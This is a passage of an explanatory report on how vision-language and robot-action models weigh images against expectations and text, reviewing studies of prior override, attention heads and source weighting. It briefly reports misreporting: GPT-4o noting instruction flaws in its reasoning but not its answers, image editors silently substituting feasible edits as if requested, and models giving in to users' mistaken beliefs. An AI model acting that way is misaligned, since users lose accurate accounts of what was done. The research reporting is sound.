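# How an AI agent should act when what it sees contradicts what it expects

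## What it means for perception and expectation to disagree

Many AI systems now work from pictures as well as words. They help read scans, sort photographs, steer robot arms and drive cars, and they come to each new picture with expectations about what it will contain. These expectations usually help, because most pictures are ordinary. When a picture is unusual, the system has to rely on what the camera shows, rely on what it expected, or compromise between the two.

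An AI system trained on much of the internet has seen countless examples of the fact that dogs have four legs. If it is shown a photograph of a five-legged dog and asked how many legs the dog has, it can answer "five" from the picture or "four" from general knowledge. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 familiar animals, discarded any picture where the extra leg was unclear, and asked in neutral words how many legs the animal had. The models made no mistakes on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects, but were right only 2.5% of the time on the five-legged mammals. Newer models have since replaced those five, so this figure is a poor guide to how a current model would do.

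Perception and expectation disagree when an image supports one answer or action and an expectation supports another. The disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. If a dog in an ordinary family photo appears to have five legs, the fifth more likely belongs to a second dog standing behind it.

### From a picture and a sentence to an answer or a movement

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers usually build one on top of a language model. Some train the language model on text alone and add the image-reading parts afterwards, while others mix text and images from early in training.

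In the common design, a component called a vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A second component converts those lists into "image tokens", which have the same format that the language model uses for words. These are placed in a sequence with the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence passes through a few dozen layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a position draw information from earlier positions, which is how details of the picture reach the position where the answer will begin. There the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, including "four" and "five", and it normally outputs the token with the highest score.

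*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compares eleven open models that take in images in eight ways. One has no vision encoder and takes in raw patches. Another keeps the image out of the token sequence and gives the language layers access to it through a separate connection. In every model, information about the relevant object arrived at the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. The paper tracks the margin, which is the logit of the answer the image supports minus the logit of the expected answer. For the dog, that is the logit of "five" minus the logit of "four". The margin combines whatever the model has drawn from the photograph with whatever it learned about dogs in training.

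A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In a typical design, such as the main test system in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), a small vision-language model (VLM) turns several camera views into visual tokens and the instruction into language tokens. A second network, the "action expert", takes both and generates the motion. *AdaVLA* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with the robot's current state as an extra input and an "action chunk", a short run of future movements, as the output. *ActionCache* (2026) describes two main ways to produce that output. Some VLAs convert movement into discrete tokens and predict them one after another, much as a VLM predicts words. Others start from a chunk of random numbers and refine it over several passes into a smooth movement. These VLAs are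 trained on recorded demonstrations to learn which direction leads from the random numbers towards the demonstrated movements.

The difference in output affects how a model can report a conflict. A VLM can say in words that there is no mug on the table. A VLA that outputs only movement has no way to report this unless its designers add one. When told to pick up the missing mug, it still produces a chunk of numbers, and a bystander has to work out what went wrong from the path of the arm.

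### Where the expectation comes from

The language prior is what a model expects from its training on text, before it looks at the image. To measure it, Vankadaru and DuTell ask each question without the picture and record how strongly the model favours the usual answer. One of their pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. They count this as a conflict for a given model only if that model answers "parrot" without the image, because a model that doesn't expect a parrot can't fail by following that expectation. A language prior about dogs, for example, can be right about nearly all dogs but contains no information about the particular dog in a picture.

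Text context is text supplied with the task, such as an instruction, a clinical note, a retrieved document or a person's reply. It can give correct or incorrect information about the particular case. An instruction is often wrong because it contains a false premise, an assumption that the scene contradicts. For example, *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), which tests systems that edit pictures on request, includes an instruction to tilt "the second wine glass from the right" in a picture with only one wine glass.

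Another party's report usually reaches the model as text context too, but it needs separate handling because of where it comes from. A person who reports what is in a scene may have had a better view of it, may have had no view at all, or may be repeating something the model told them a minute earlier. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studies models that give in to a user's mistaken belief. Its scoring rules allow a model to treat the user's belief as a hypothesis and test it against the picture, but count it as a fault if the model takes the belief itself as a reason to revise its reading and moves towards the wrong answer. A person's disagreement is a fair reason for the model to reconsider, but it has to do so by checking the picture again.

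### Three faults that look the same from outside

If someone shows a model the five-legged dog and it answers "four", they know that the answer is wrong but not why. The answer reads as smoothly as a correct one would, and at least three different things inside the model could have produced it.

The model may not have seen the leg. "Seeing" here means only that the numbers the model computes contain the information in usable form. Detail can disappear before the image reaches the network. Three of the models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested receive every image at a fixed 224 or 336 pixels, and blurring the full-size photograph hardly affected their answers because shrinking it removed most of the blur. Shrinking could also remove a thin leg from a large photograph. The natural remedy is a closer or sharper picture.

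Alternatively, the model may have detected the leg but answered according to its expectation, which Vankadaru and DuTell call by its established name, prior override. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, looked for prior override in ten VLMs with pictures such as a blue banana, which the models sometimes called yellow. They trained simple classifiers to read the true colour from the models' early layers. The classifiers did almost equally well whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". The strength of a model's colour encoding only weakly predicted whether it would answer correctly (a correlation of 0.198), while the gap between its scores for the two answers at the last layer was a strong predictor (0.847).

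A classifier can pick up information that the rest of the network never uses, so this alone would not prove much. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore also took internal activations from a run on an ordinary yellow banana and inserted them into a run on the blue one. That switched 60 to 84% of the answers from the colour in the picture to the expected one. This shows that the models rely on this colour information when they answer correctly, but it is less direct evidence about the cases where they answered "yellow". Still, measures that should help a model that cannot see the object did little here. In the nine models where Vankadaru and DuTell tried them, neither sharpening the contradicting object nor cropping the picture to it made the answers match the image reliably more often.

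The third possibility is that the model detects the conflict but leaves it out of its answer. Yan, Li and colleagues (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2025) paired images with instructions that had a hidden flaw, such as a missing object or an impossible task. They had each model write its reasoning and final answer in separate fields, and scored each field. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, identified the flaw in its reasoning 40.9% of the time but in its answer only 17.7% of the time. The four open models showed almost no gap, because their reasoning mostly missed the flaw too.

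Yan and colleagues also asked models about the flaws directly, for instance by asking whether the object was present. OpenAI's o3 then got 83% right, compared with 31% when it had to raise the problem unprompted. But direct questions can overstate some models' ability. Every item contained a flaw, so the correct reply was always the same within each category, and a model that tended to say "no" could do well on missing objects without checking for them. Qwen2.5-VL's scores of 96% on missing objects and 3% on contradictions fit that pattern. Such a habit cannot explain o3's result, because o3 scored above 75% both where the correct reply was "yes" and where it was "no".

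A model can fail to mention a conflict even when its answer is right. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) started models' reasoning with a false statement about the picture and examined 3,000 of the resulting chains of thought. The chains that ended in the false answer almost never mentioned a conflict, and more than half of those that recovered the truth didn't mention one either. The misled models still attended to the image nearly as much as the others, so measuring attention would have missed the problem. Some of the picture-editing systems in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* even replaced an impossible request with a feasible one and presented the result as what the user had asked for.

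### Acting, hedging, asking, deferring and abstaining

A system acts when it commits to one reading and goes ahead, for example by reporting five legs or closing the gripper. It hedges when it answers with stated uncertainty or takes a cautious action that keeps options open, such as slowing down. A verbal hedge is only as good as its calibration, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an agent misreads a screen at the first step, a confidence estimate based only on the later text can be well calibrated and still rest on that unquestioned misreading.

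An agent that asks another party for information keeps the decision, while an agent that defers lets the other party's judgement settle it. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve the same exchange of words. Suppose that a photo archive uses software to record how many legs each animal has, and the software sends the owner of the dog picture the message, "How many legs do you see?" The owner replies "five". If the software is asking, it weighs the reply against the other evidence and may still record "four", for example because a second dog's tail is visible in the same corner. If it is deferring, it records "five" whatever the picture shows. The software can therefore limit the damage from a mistaken reply only if it is asking. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction between seeking clarification, where the agent retains control, and deferring, where it hands the choice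 to another decision-maker.

An agent abstains when it withholds an answer or an action, which leaves the matter open. It defers when it leaves the decision to someone else, who may be no better placed to make it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, studied models that can output "PASS" and leave the case to an outside decision-maker. They showed that the older method, which gives the model a fixed penalty for every pass, is the special case in which the outside decision-maker performs equally well on every example. In one of their examples, a skin-cancer model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor working with it is even worse. The model should then give its own answer even though it is uncertain. An uncertain agent should therefore defer only when the other party is likely to do better.

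Other papers use these words differently, which makes published scores hard to compare. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark for robots, classifies every response as "act" or "abstain". A clarifying question counts as "abstain", while a plan to check a cup's temperature and lift it only if it is cool counts as "act". In this report's terms, the question is asking and the plan is close to hedging. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also groups asking, flagging a risk and refusing together. A system could therefore get a high abstention score on either by asking sensible questions or by simply refusing. Which response is best depends on the downsides of each in the given situation.

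### The ideal observer

An agent is sometimes right to overrule an image, so judging when it is wrong to do so requires a standard. The usual one comes from research on human perception. Early experiments seemed to show that one sense dominates another. For example, people who held a square while looking at it through a distorting lens judged its shape almost entirely by sight. Later work found that touch could dominate if the view was poor enough.

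Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion*, accounted for both results with a single rule. Four people judged the height of a ridge, about 55 mm tall, by looking at it, by feeling it between finger and thumb, or by doing both at once. The ridge was a simulation, so the experimenters could make the seen height differ from the felt height by up to 6 mm, and could make the view less reliable by adding visual noise. They first measured how precise each sense was on its own. The rule then predicts that each sense will count in proportion to its reliability, meaning one divided by the variance (σ²) of its estimates:

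weight of sight = (1/σ²_sight) ÷ (1/σ²_sight + 1/σ²_touch)

People could tell two ridges apart by touch alone when the heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight alone, they needed a difference of from 4% with a clean display to 20% with the noisiest. With these thresholds, the formula gives sight about 82% of the weight in the clean condition and about 15% in the noisiest. When people used both senses together, their judgements closely followed the formula's predictions. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so the weighting must have adjusted within the one second that each ridge was present.

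An ideal observer follows Bayes' rule, weighing each source of evidence by its reliability. The evidence that people do this is limited. In Ernst and Banks's experiment on judging the height of a ridge, the conflicts between sources never exceeded 11% of the height, and none of the four participants noticed them. They suggested that with larger discrepancies the nervous system might discount one source altogether. The experiment also used a quantity for which a weighted average makes sense, unlike the number of legs on a dog, where it could give an impossible answer such as 4.3.

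For a choice between separate answers, the same idea takes another form, which Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, set out for VLMs. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. With *t* for the text and *v* for the image:

log [P(five | t, v) / P(four | t, v)] = log [P(five) / P(four)] + log [P(t | five) / P(t | four)] + log [P(v | five) / P(v | four)]

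The first term on the right is the prior. The last is the logarithm of how many times more likely this image would be if the dog had five legs than if it had four. A blurred image is about equally likely either way, so the ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the total barely changes. Reliability needs no separate weight because the ratio already accounts for it.

The terms can be added only if errors in the text are independent of errors in the image, given the true number of legs. Captions often violate this assumption. If someone wrote "a dog with four legs" after glancing at the same murky photograph, the poor image may have caused them to miss the leg too, and adding their caption at full strength would count one mistake twice. If the writer never looked, the caption would be the same whatever the dog was like, so its ratio is 1 and it should add nothing.

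In an invented example, the prior is 98% for four legs and 2% for five, or odds of 49 to 1. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so each piece of evidence multiplies or divides those odds.

| Evidence | Resulting odds | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 49 to 1 for four | Four, 98% |
| Murky photograph, 20 to 1 for five | 2.45 to 1 for four | Four, about 71% |
| Clear photograph, 1,000 to 1 for five | about 20 to 1 for five | Five, about 95% |
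| Clear photograph, plus an independent caption, 5 to 1 for four | about 4 to 1 for five | Five, about 80% |

In the murky photograph row, the evidence of 20 to 1 for "five" looks decisive on its own, yet "four" is still the better answer. That answer will be wrong nearly three times in ten, so hedging is attractive. A tester who accepts only "five" would mark the ideal observer down for answering "four".

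The conclusion depends heavily on the 98% prior. Real dogs with five legs are far rarer than one in fifty, but the relevant group is photographs that someone has asked about, which includes edited pictures and trick questions. Software that sorts holiday photos should start with a stronger prior for four legs than software that checks images for tampering. An overconfident prior can also lead to a wrong answer even when the calculation is correct. If the prior odds are 9,999 to 1 for four legs, the probability of four legs is still about 91% after the clear photograph.

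*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) tests the formula by measuring how far an image and a misleading document each move a model's log-odds alone, and whether together they move them by the sum. If the image alone has little effect, the problem is in perception. If the image alone has a strong effect but the model follows a document that the image should have outweighed, the problem is in how the model combines them. VLMs do not in general give the two sources equal weight, and they differ in which one they favour. The test takes a model's own evidence and prior as given, so a model with the 9,999-to-1 prior could pass it and still miscount legs.

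By this standard, always trusting the image gives the worse answer for the murky photograph, and always trusting the text gives the worse answer for the clear one. Basavaraj and Chandel likewise say that a model that reads documents alongside pictures should rely on a legible document when it can hardly make out the picture, and on a sharp picture when the document merely contradicts it.

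## Pictures that contradict what a model already knows

The five-legged dog comes from a larger test in which Vo and colleagues altered seven kinds of picture and asked neutral questions about them. They changed the stripes or circles in car and shoe logos, and added or removed one star or stripe on national flags. They also removed or swapped one piece on a chessboard set up for play, and added or removed a row or column on boards for games such as Go. No text misled the models, so any wrong expectation came from training or from the picture itself.

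| Altered picture | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards with a row or column too many or too few | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
| National flags | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids with one odd cell | 22.4% |
| Chessboards with a piece missing or swapped | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |

The models averaged 17% overall. This overstates how well they did, because the illusion questions had yes-or-no answers and guessing gets half of them right. Without those questions, the average is about 11%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

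About 76% of the models' answers were the familiar ones, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo that had four. This suggests that the models answered from expectation, but a model that overlooked one stripe would also answer "three". In another experiment, Vo and colleagues removed the background around the subject, and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%, so the surroundings must have prompted many of those answers. Accuracy rose only to 38%, though, because other wrong answers increased from about 7% to 27%. The models still often miscounted when less of the picture suggested the familiar number.

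Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, found a related effect when they gave Vo and colleagues' counting questions to two open models. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave the familiar count for 76% of the altered pictures, but for only 17% of the same questions asked without a picture. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't name an animal, so the model has to recognise a puma in the picture before it can expect four legs. The picture therefore prompts the expectation that it contradicts.

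Later models also did badly on altered counts. Vo and colleagues got similar results from GPT-5 and Grok-4. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 15% of counting questions about altered pictures correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered 20%. Nearly all their wrong answers were the familiar count. GPT-5 reached 85% on altered industrial pictures, so the problem varies a lot with the subject. In Ding and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-8B got 4% of the questions right, and 8% when given the pictures in finer detail. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may do better.

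A general inability to count can't explain scores this low. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested models on plain arrays of dots, and every model scored near the maximum for up to four dots. Gemini 3.7 Flash could count about 150 dots with 80% accuracy. Legs are harder to count than dots, though, because they cross and hide one another.

### How clear the picture is and how strong the expectation is

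Vankadaru and DuTell investigated why a model's answer matches the picture in some conflicts but not others. They collected 2,320 conflicts and drew most of their results from WHOOPS, a set of implausible scenes that includes the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. The eleven open models they tested gave the answer the picture supports in 64% to 82% of these conflicts, depending on the model.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier turned the WHOOPS scenes into a sentence-completion test called WHOOPS-AHA. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model must complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, the open model LLaVA-NeXT gives "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" falls to 17% and "sun" gets 26%. Over 436 such items, the expected word was more probable than the pictured one only 27% of the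 time.

These results look very different from the 2% score on extra legs. In the WHOOPS scenes, the unexpected thing is often a whole object with its own name, such as an eagle or the sun. A fifth leg is thin and looks like the other four, and the model can report it only by counting.

To find out what shifts the balance, Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the pictures or added noise in steps. They then fitted this equation for each model:

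log-odds that the answer matches the picture = *a* · log τ − *b* · π + *c*

Here τ is the picture's clarity, which is 1 for the original and 1/(1 + σ²) after a blur of width σ. π is the strength of the expectation, measured as the margin in favour of the expected answer when the model sees no picture, relative to the average item. The weights *a* and *b* set how much each factor matters, and *c* is a constant.

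For LLaVA-1.5, the weights are *a* = 0.31 and *b* = 0.22. A blur of σ = 8 pixels lowers τ to 1/65 and multiplies the odds that the answer matches the picture by about 0.27, which reduces a 75% chance to about 45%. Strengthening the expectation by one logit multiplies the odds by 0.80, which reduces a 75% chance to about 71%.

Both effects were clear in ten of the eleven models. In the eleventh, Gemma-3, the effect of expectation was too small to be sure of. The two effects seem to be independent. In the seven fits where Vankadaru and DuTell blurred pictures at a fixed input size, the strongest blur cut the share of answers that matched the picture by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the expectation was weak or strong. An ideal observer also adds up evidence this way, but Vankadaru and DuTell didn't test whether the models give each factor the right weight. Clarity also mattered for three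 commercial models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

Still, the equation poorly predicts how a model will answer for any single picture. On pictures that Vankadaru and DuTell had not used to fit it, the two factors explained only 3 to 10% of the deviance, a measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit what happened. Given one conflict where the answer matched the picture and one where it didn't, the equation would rank them correctly 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

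In a picture, the object that contradicts the expectation matters most. Blurring only that object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, while turning an equal area elsewhere grey changed it by at most 0.13. Shrinking the object to half its size also lowered the margin in the four models tested. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred a whole picture and then restored only the object, the share of answers that matched the picture rose by 10 to 35 percentage points. But enlarging an object that was already clear helped no more than sharpening it had.

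The object mattered less in ordinary photographs. When Vankadaru and DuTell asked three models yes-or-no questions about them, turning the object grey shifted the margin about as much as turning everything else grey. The models' expectation on these questions was mostly a habit of favoring "yes" or "no", so the finding about objects may hold only when a model has specific knowledge that the picture can contradict.

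### Removing and amplifying attention heads

Each layer of a model computes attention with several parallel units called heads. Vankadaru and DuTell looked for the 20 heads in each model whose output most raised the score of the answer the picture supports. They chose the heads using half of the conflicts and tested them on the other half.

The researchers removed a head by replacing its output with its average output. In seven of the eight architectures, removing all 20 heads made the model switch to the expected answer in 4 to 25% of the cases where its answer had matched the picture. Removing random heads from the same layers did so in at most 6.5% of those cases. In the eighth architecture, Gemma-3, this way of choosing heads found none that had much effect.

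Vankadaru and DuTell then tried the reverse, amplifying the chosen heads in conflicts where the model had given the expected answer. They tripled how far each head's output departed from its average, and this recovered the picture's answer in 12 to 33% of those cases across nine models. Amplifying random heads recovered fewer answers in eight of the nine. The method transferred poorly to a second set of pictures, where the chosen heads beat random ones in only five models and amplifying them made more correct answers wrong than the researchers had set in advance as acceptable.

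Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that a picture's influence is easier to remove than to restore. The head experiments alone don't establish this, because removal didn't change a larger share of answers than amplification did. Better evidence comes from three models in which they deleted the main patterns of variation from the image tokens. This changed 34 to 42% of the answers that had matched the picture, whereas enhancing a clear object had not reliably helped.

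Prior override also doesn't seem to have a separate mechanism that a developer could switch off. When Vankadaru and DuTell repeated the analysis on pictures that agreed with the model's expectation, the information followed the same route and removing the same heads had a similar effect. In their account, a model that answers "parrot" is processing the picture in the ordinary way, but the signal for "eagle" is too weak to change the answer.

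Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied the opposite error. They showed five open models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. The models were right 92 to 96% of the time when the object had its normal colour, but only 18 to 56% when it was recoloured. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which supplied the pictures, had already found that models tend to describe what they see even when asked about general facts.

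Lietzow and colleagues then removed fewer than 5% of the heads. Of the answers that had correctly given the usual colour, 68 to 96% changed to the colour in the picture. When the question was about the strawberry in the picture, removing the same heads changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers. They conclude that models follow the picture by default and need these heads to answer from stored knowledge.

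This seems to conflict with models reporting four legs on a five-legged dog, but the experiment excluded such cases because Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. Their data therefore show how a model retrieves stored knowledge when asked for it, which may differ from how that knowledge interferes with its answers when nobody asks for it. They acknowledge that the wording of the questions may account for part of the difference. When they instead chose heads by changing the picture and keeping the question the same, removing those heads changed up to 41% of the answers about the picture.

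### Whether the model saw the detail

"It saw the leg and overruled it" is true only if information about the leg reached the part of the network that produces the answer and the expectation outweighed it there. The information is less likely to have reached that part if nobody can recover the leg from the model's activations, if the model can't point to the leg when asked, or if a more detailed picture fixes the answer. If strengthening the picture's signal inside the model makes no difference, it is less likely that the expectation outweighed the information.

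Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, argue that researchers are too quick to blame perception. They trained an image generator, using only ordinary photographs, to redraw pictures from the image tokens in a model's last layer. Nothing in that training would lead it to add a leg. They then showed Vo and colleagues' pictures of altered animals to three small models. The models almost never counted the legs correctly, but the redrawn animal had the altered number of legs in 93 to 98% of cases.

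The redrawing is strong evidence that the fifth leg isn't lost when the model takes in the picture. It is weaker evidence that the model has registered five legs, because a photocopier would also reproduce all five. The generator can redraw an animal from rough information about what is in each part of the picture, so the redrawing doesn't test whether the model can count legs, which requires separating them from one another and keeping a total.

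*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) also argues that perception is not the bottleneck. When three models gave eight answers to each question instead of one, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 percentage points. But that share would also rise for a model that couldn't see the detail and was guessing between two plausible answers.

Ding and colleagues tested perception by asking the models to draw a box around every leg, stripe or other part to be counted. They classed a wrong answer as a failure to see if the number of boxes was also wrong. On this measure, 69% of all Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were failures to see, and another 27% were wrong even though the model had drawn the right number of boxes. For the other model, InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 89% and 4%. If these figures are right, most of the errors on Vo and colleagues' pictures were failures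 to see rather than cases of "saw and overruled".

The box test probably exaggerates how often the models fail to see something. In a separate test with small objects, InternVL drew a correct box only 0.5% of the time but answered 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 35% without the picture, so its boxes are a poor guide to what it can see. A model that expects four legs might also stop after drawing four boxes, and its expectation would then have caused what looks like a failure to see. Both models sometimes drew boxes around objects edited out of the picture.

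Qwen's results are more informative because its boxes were better. With finer detail, it boxed the right number of parts in 44% of the altered pictures instead of 29%, so some of its failures were failures to see. But its accuracy rose only from 4% to 8%. Ding and colleagues also compared each altered picture with its original and found that when Qwen drew a different number of boxes for the two, its answer changed only 11% of the time. Qwen therefore had trouble both seeing the parts and using what it saw to answer. With finer detail, it more often saw the parts correctly but still answered wrongly.

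*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) offers another explanation. The vision and language parts of a model may represent the same concept in ways that don't match. The model can then fail to recognise a concept that both parts represent, unless that concept appeared in its training on paired pictures and text. If so, information about the fifth leg could be present in the model without ever competing with the expectation. According to the paper, making models larger is unlikely to solve this by itself.

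There is fairly good evidence that models register what a picture shows but answer from prior knowledge, at least for colours and swapped objects in open models of modest size. Vankadaru and DuTell recovered 12 to 33% of conflicts by amplifying attention heads. This is more direct evidence than the colour classifiers of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, because amplifying a signal can only help if the signal is there. In the other 67 to 88%, the signal may have been missing, or these heads may not have been enough to carry it.

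For counting, the evidence supports the weaker claim that information about the extra leg usually remains inside the model, but the model may often fail to turn it into a count of five. Nobody has run these tests on the strongest commercial models, because the tests require access to a model's activations.

### Reporting an anomaly

Suppose the photo archive's software should also alert its owner to anything strange about an animal. GPT-5 counted correctly on 15% of altered pictures, and a model with that accuracy would miss about 85% of them. The lack of an alert would therefore be weak evidence that an animal is normal.

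Telling the model to be careful doesn't help much. Vo and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on the image, and accuracy barely improved. In Li and colleagues' tests, models told to consider only the image gave the answer the image supported 46% of the time. When a sentence stated the same unusual fact and they were told to consider only the sentence, they followed the sentence 74% of the time. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) found that neither warnings nor requests to suppress the bias removed it, even though accurate information was present inside the model.

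Making the model locate the parts before it answers works better. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen the boxes it had drawn around the parts before asking the question, and its accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 8% to 30%. InternVL didn't improve, because its boxes were usually wrong. The archive's software could also compare the number of boxes with the model's direct answer and flag any mismatch. This needs no answer key, but it would miss every case where the model draws four boxes and also answers "four".

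The software can also ask the model how many legs a puma normally has without showing it the picture, then ask how many legs are visible in the picture, and report any difference. The first question should leave out the picture because Lietzow and colleagues found that a blue strawberry led models to misreport what colour strawberries usually are. The second question remains the weak point, because if the model wrongly counts four legs in the picture, there will be no difference to report.

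Vankadaru and DuTell suggest flagging cases with a strong expectation or a degraded object, where a model is most likely to ignore the picture. If the relevant part is blurred, the software should get a better picture. If it is already sharp, a person or a separate counting tool would be a better check. Clarity and expectation predict individual errors poorly, so the archive should also have someone check a random sample of the unflagged pictures.

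Any method that makes a model follow the picture more closely can also cause false alarms. When Ding and colleagues asked models whether an object was present and made them locate it first, the models answered "yes" every time they had drawn a box for an object that was no longer there. In an archive where almost every dog has four legs, even a small rate of false alarms could produce more false reports of dogs with an unusual number of legs than correct ones.

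## Written passages that contradict the picture

The altered animals and logos came with no misleading text. But many systems read a picture together with a passage about it, such as a caption, a web page or a document from a search. Suppose the photo archive's software finds a catalogue entry describing a bus as red, while the photograph clearly shows a blue one. The entry is probably wrong, but it could be right if the photograph has a colour cast.

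### Blind faith in text, and results that disagreed

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten vision-language models 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, maths problems and web pages. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one accurate description and one false one, each with enough detail to answer the question without the picture. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

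To measure reliance on text, Deng and colleagues took the questions where a model gave one answer from the picture alone and another from the text alone. They then showed it both. The text preference ratio is the number of answers that matched the text, divided by the number that matched either source. These are the results for six of the models on everyday photographs with false descriptions:

| Model | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with false text | Text preference ratio |
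|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku | 50% | 26% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |

Deng and colleagues called this "blind faith in text". The phrase describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B well, but not Claude Sonnet. How well it fits also depends on the task. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio was 70% on maths problems but 3% when the model had to name the brand behind a web page. Accuracy can also fall sharply when the ratio is low. On photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 35 points with a ratio of 29%, which suggests that many of its answers matched neither the picture nor the text.

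Ignoring the text would also lead to mistakes, since accurate descriptions raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79% to 92%. Telling a model which source to use made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image.

Other researchers soon found models that favoured the picture. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) edited the text by rule or by hand so that it contradicted a picture, for example by changing one root of a polynomial whose graph the model could see. GPT-4o's answers followed the image more often than the text by 52 percentage points when deciding whether two points in a network were connected, and by 42 when finding the roots of polynomials. They followed the text more often by 65 points when deciding whether a function was convex. The preprint's largest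 margin in favour of the text, for any model, was 74.4 points, which became 85.1 in the published version.

Models tended to follow the text on easy questions and the picture on harder ones. With polynomials, they relied on the formula when the graph was a straight line and increasingly on the graph as the degree rose. This was often sensible, since GPT-4o found the roots 99% of the time from the graph, where red dots marked them, but only 35% of the time from the formula. Accuracy doesn't fully explain which source the models followed, though. GPT-4o judged convexity about equally well from the graph (93%) and the formula (94%), but still strongly favoured the formula when they disagreed.

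Two models can also respond differently to the same conflicts. On CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled set of conflicts introduced in *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the picture 9% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 81%.

Jia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, found that ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly kept their original answer when given contradicting evidence. But the false evidence described a different photograph of the same thing, such as another picture of the Sydney Opera House captioned "Eiffel Tower". The models had less reason to apply that caption to the picture in the question, and their own knowledge of the building also contradicted the caption.

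### One weight for each source

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, began to explain these differences by varying how hard each source was to use. They asked six models for the colour of a square, and made the picture harder by shrinking the square or partly covering it. The text either named another colour outright or required a deduction, for example by saying that the square matched a morpho butterfly's wings. In all six models, the chance of following the text fell steadily as the text became harder relative to the picture. The Qwen models were as likely to follow the text as the picture only when the text was clearly easier, while the LLaVA models reached that point at about equal difficulty or when the text was harder.

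A model could produce this pattern by switching to whichever source it is more certain about, or by blending the two. To distinguish these possibilities, Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 conflicts from scanned documents, everyday photographs and other real-world scenes. In one, the picture shows a clear blue sky and the passage describes an overcast grey one. They blurred each picture in six steps and, separately, replaced between none and all of the words in the passage with random ones. This gave 36 versions of each conflict.

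For each version, they measured a model's log-odds between the text's answer and the picture's answer with both sources present. They also measured these log-odds with the passage alone, with the picture alone and with neither. Their formula predicts the first measurement from the other three:

log-odds for the text's answer = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

Here π₀ is the model's log-odds given only the question. The text evidence, e_T, is how far the passage alone moves the log-odds from π₀. The image evidence, e_V, is how far the picture alone moves them, and it is usually negative because the picture supports the other answer. Each model has two weights for each set of pictures, β_T for text and β_V for images. An ideal observer would add the evidence at full strength, so both of its weights would be 1.

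Barua and colleagues fitted the weights using only versions in which at least one source was intact. They then predicted the log-odds for new questions with both sources degraded. R² measures how much of the variation in the log-odds a rule accounts for, and 1 is a perfect prediction. The table gives the range of R² across four open models, averaged over the three sets of pictures.

| Rule | R² |
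|---|---|
| Follow the source that gives the more confident answer | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Add both sources at full strength | 0.48 to 0.72 |
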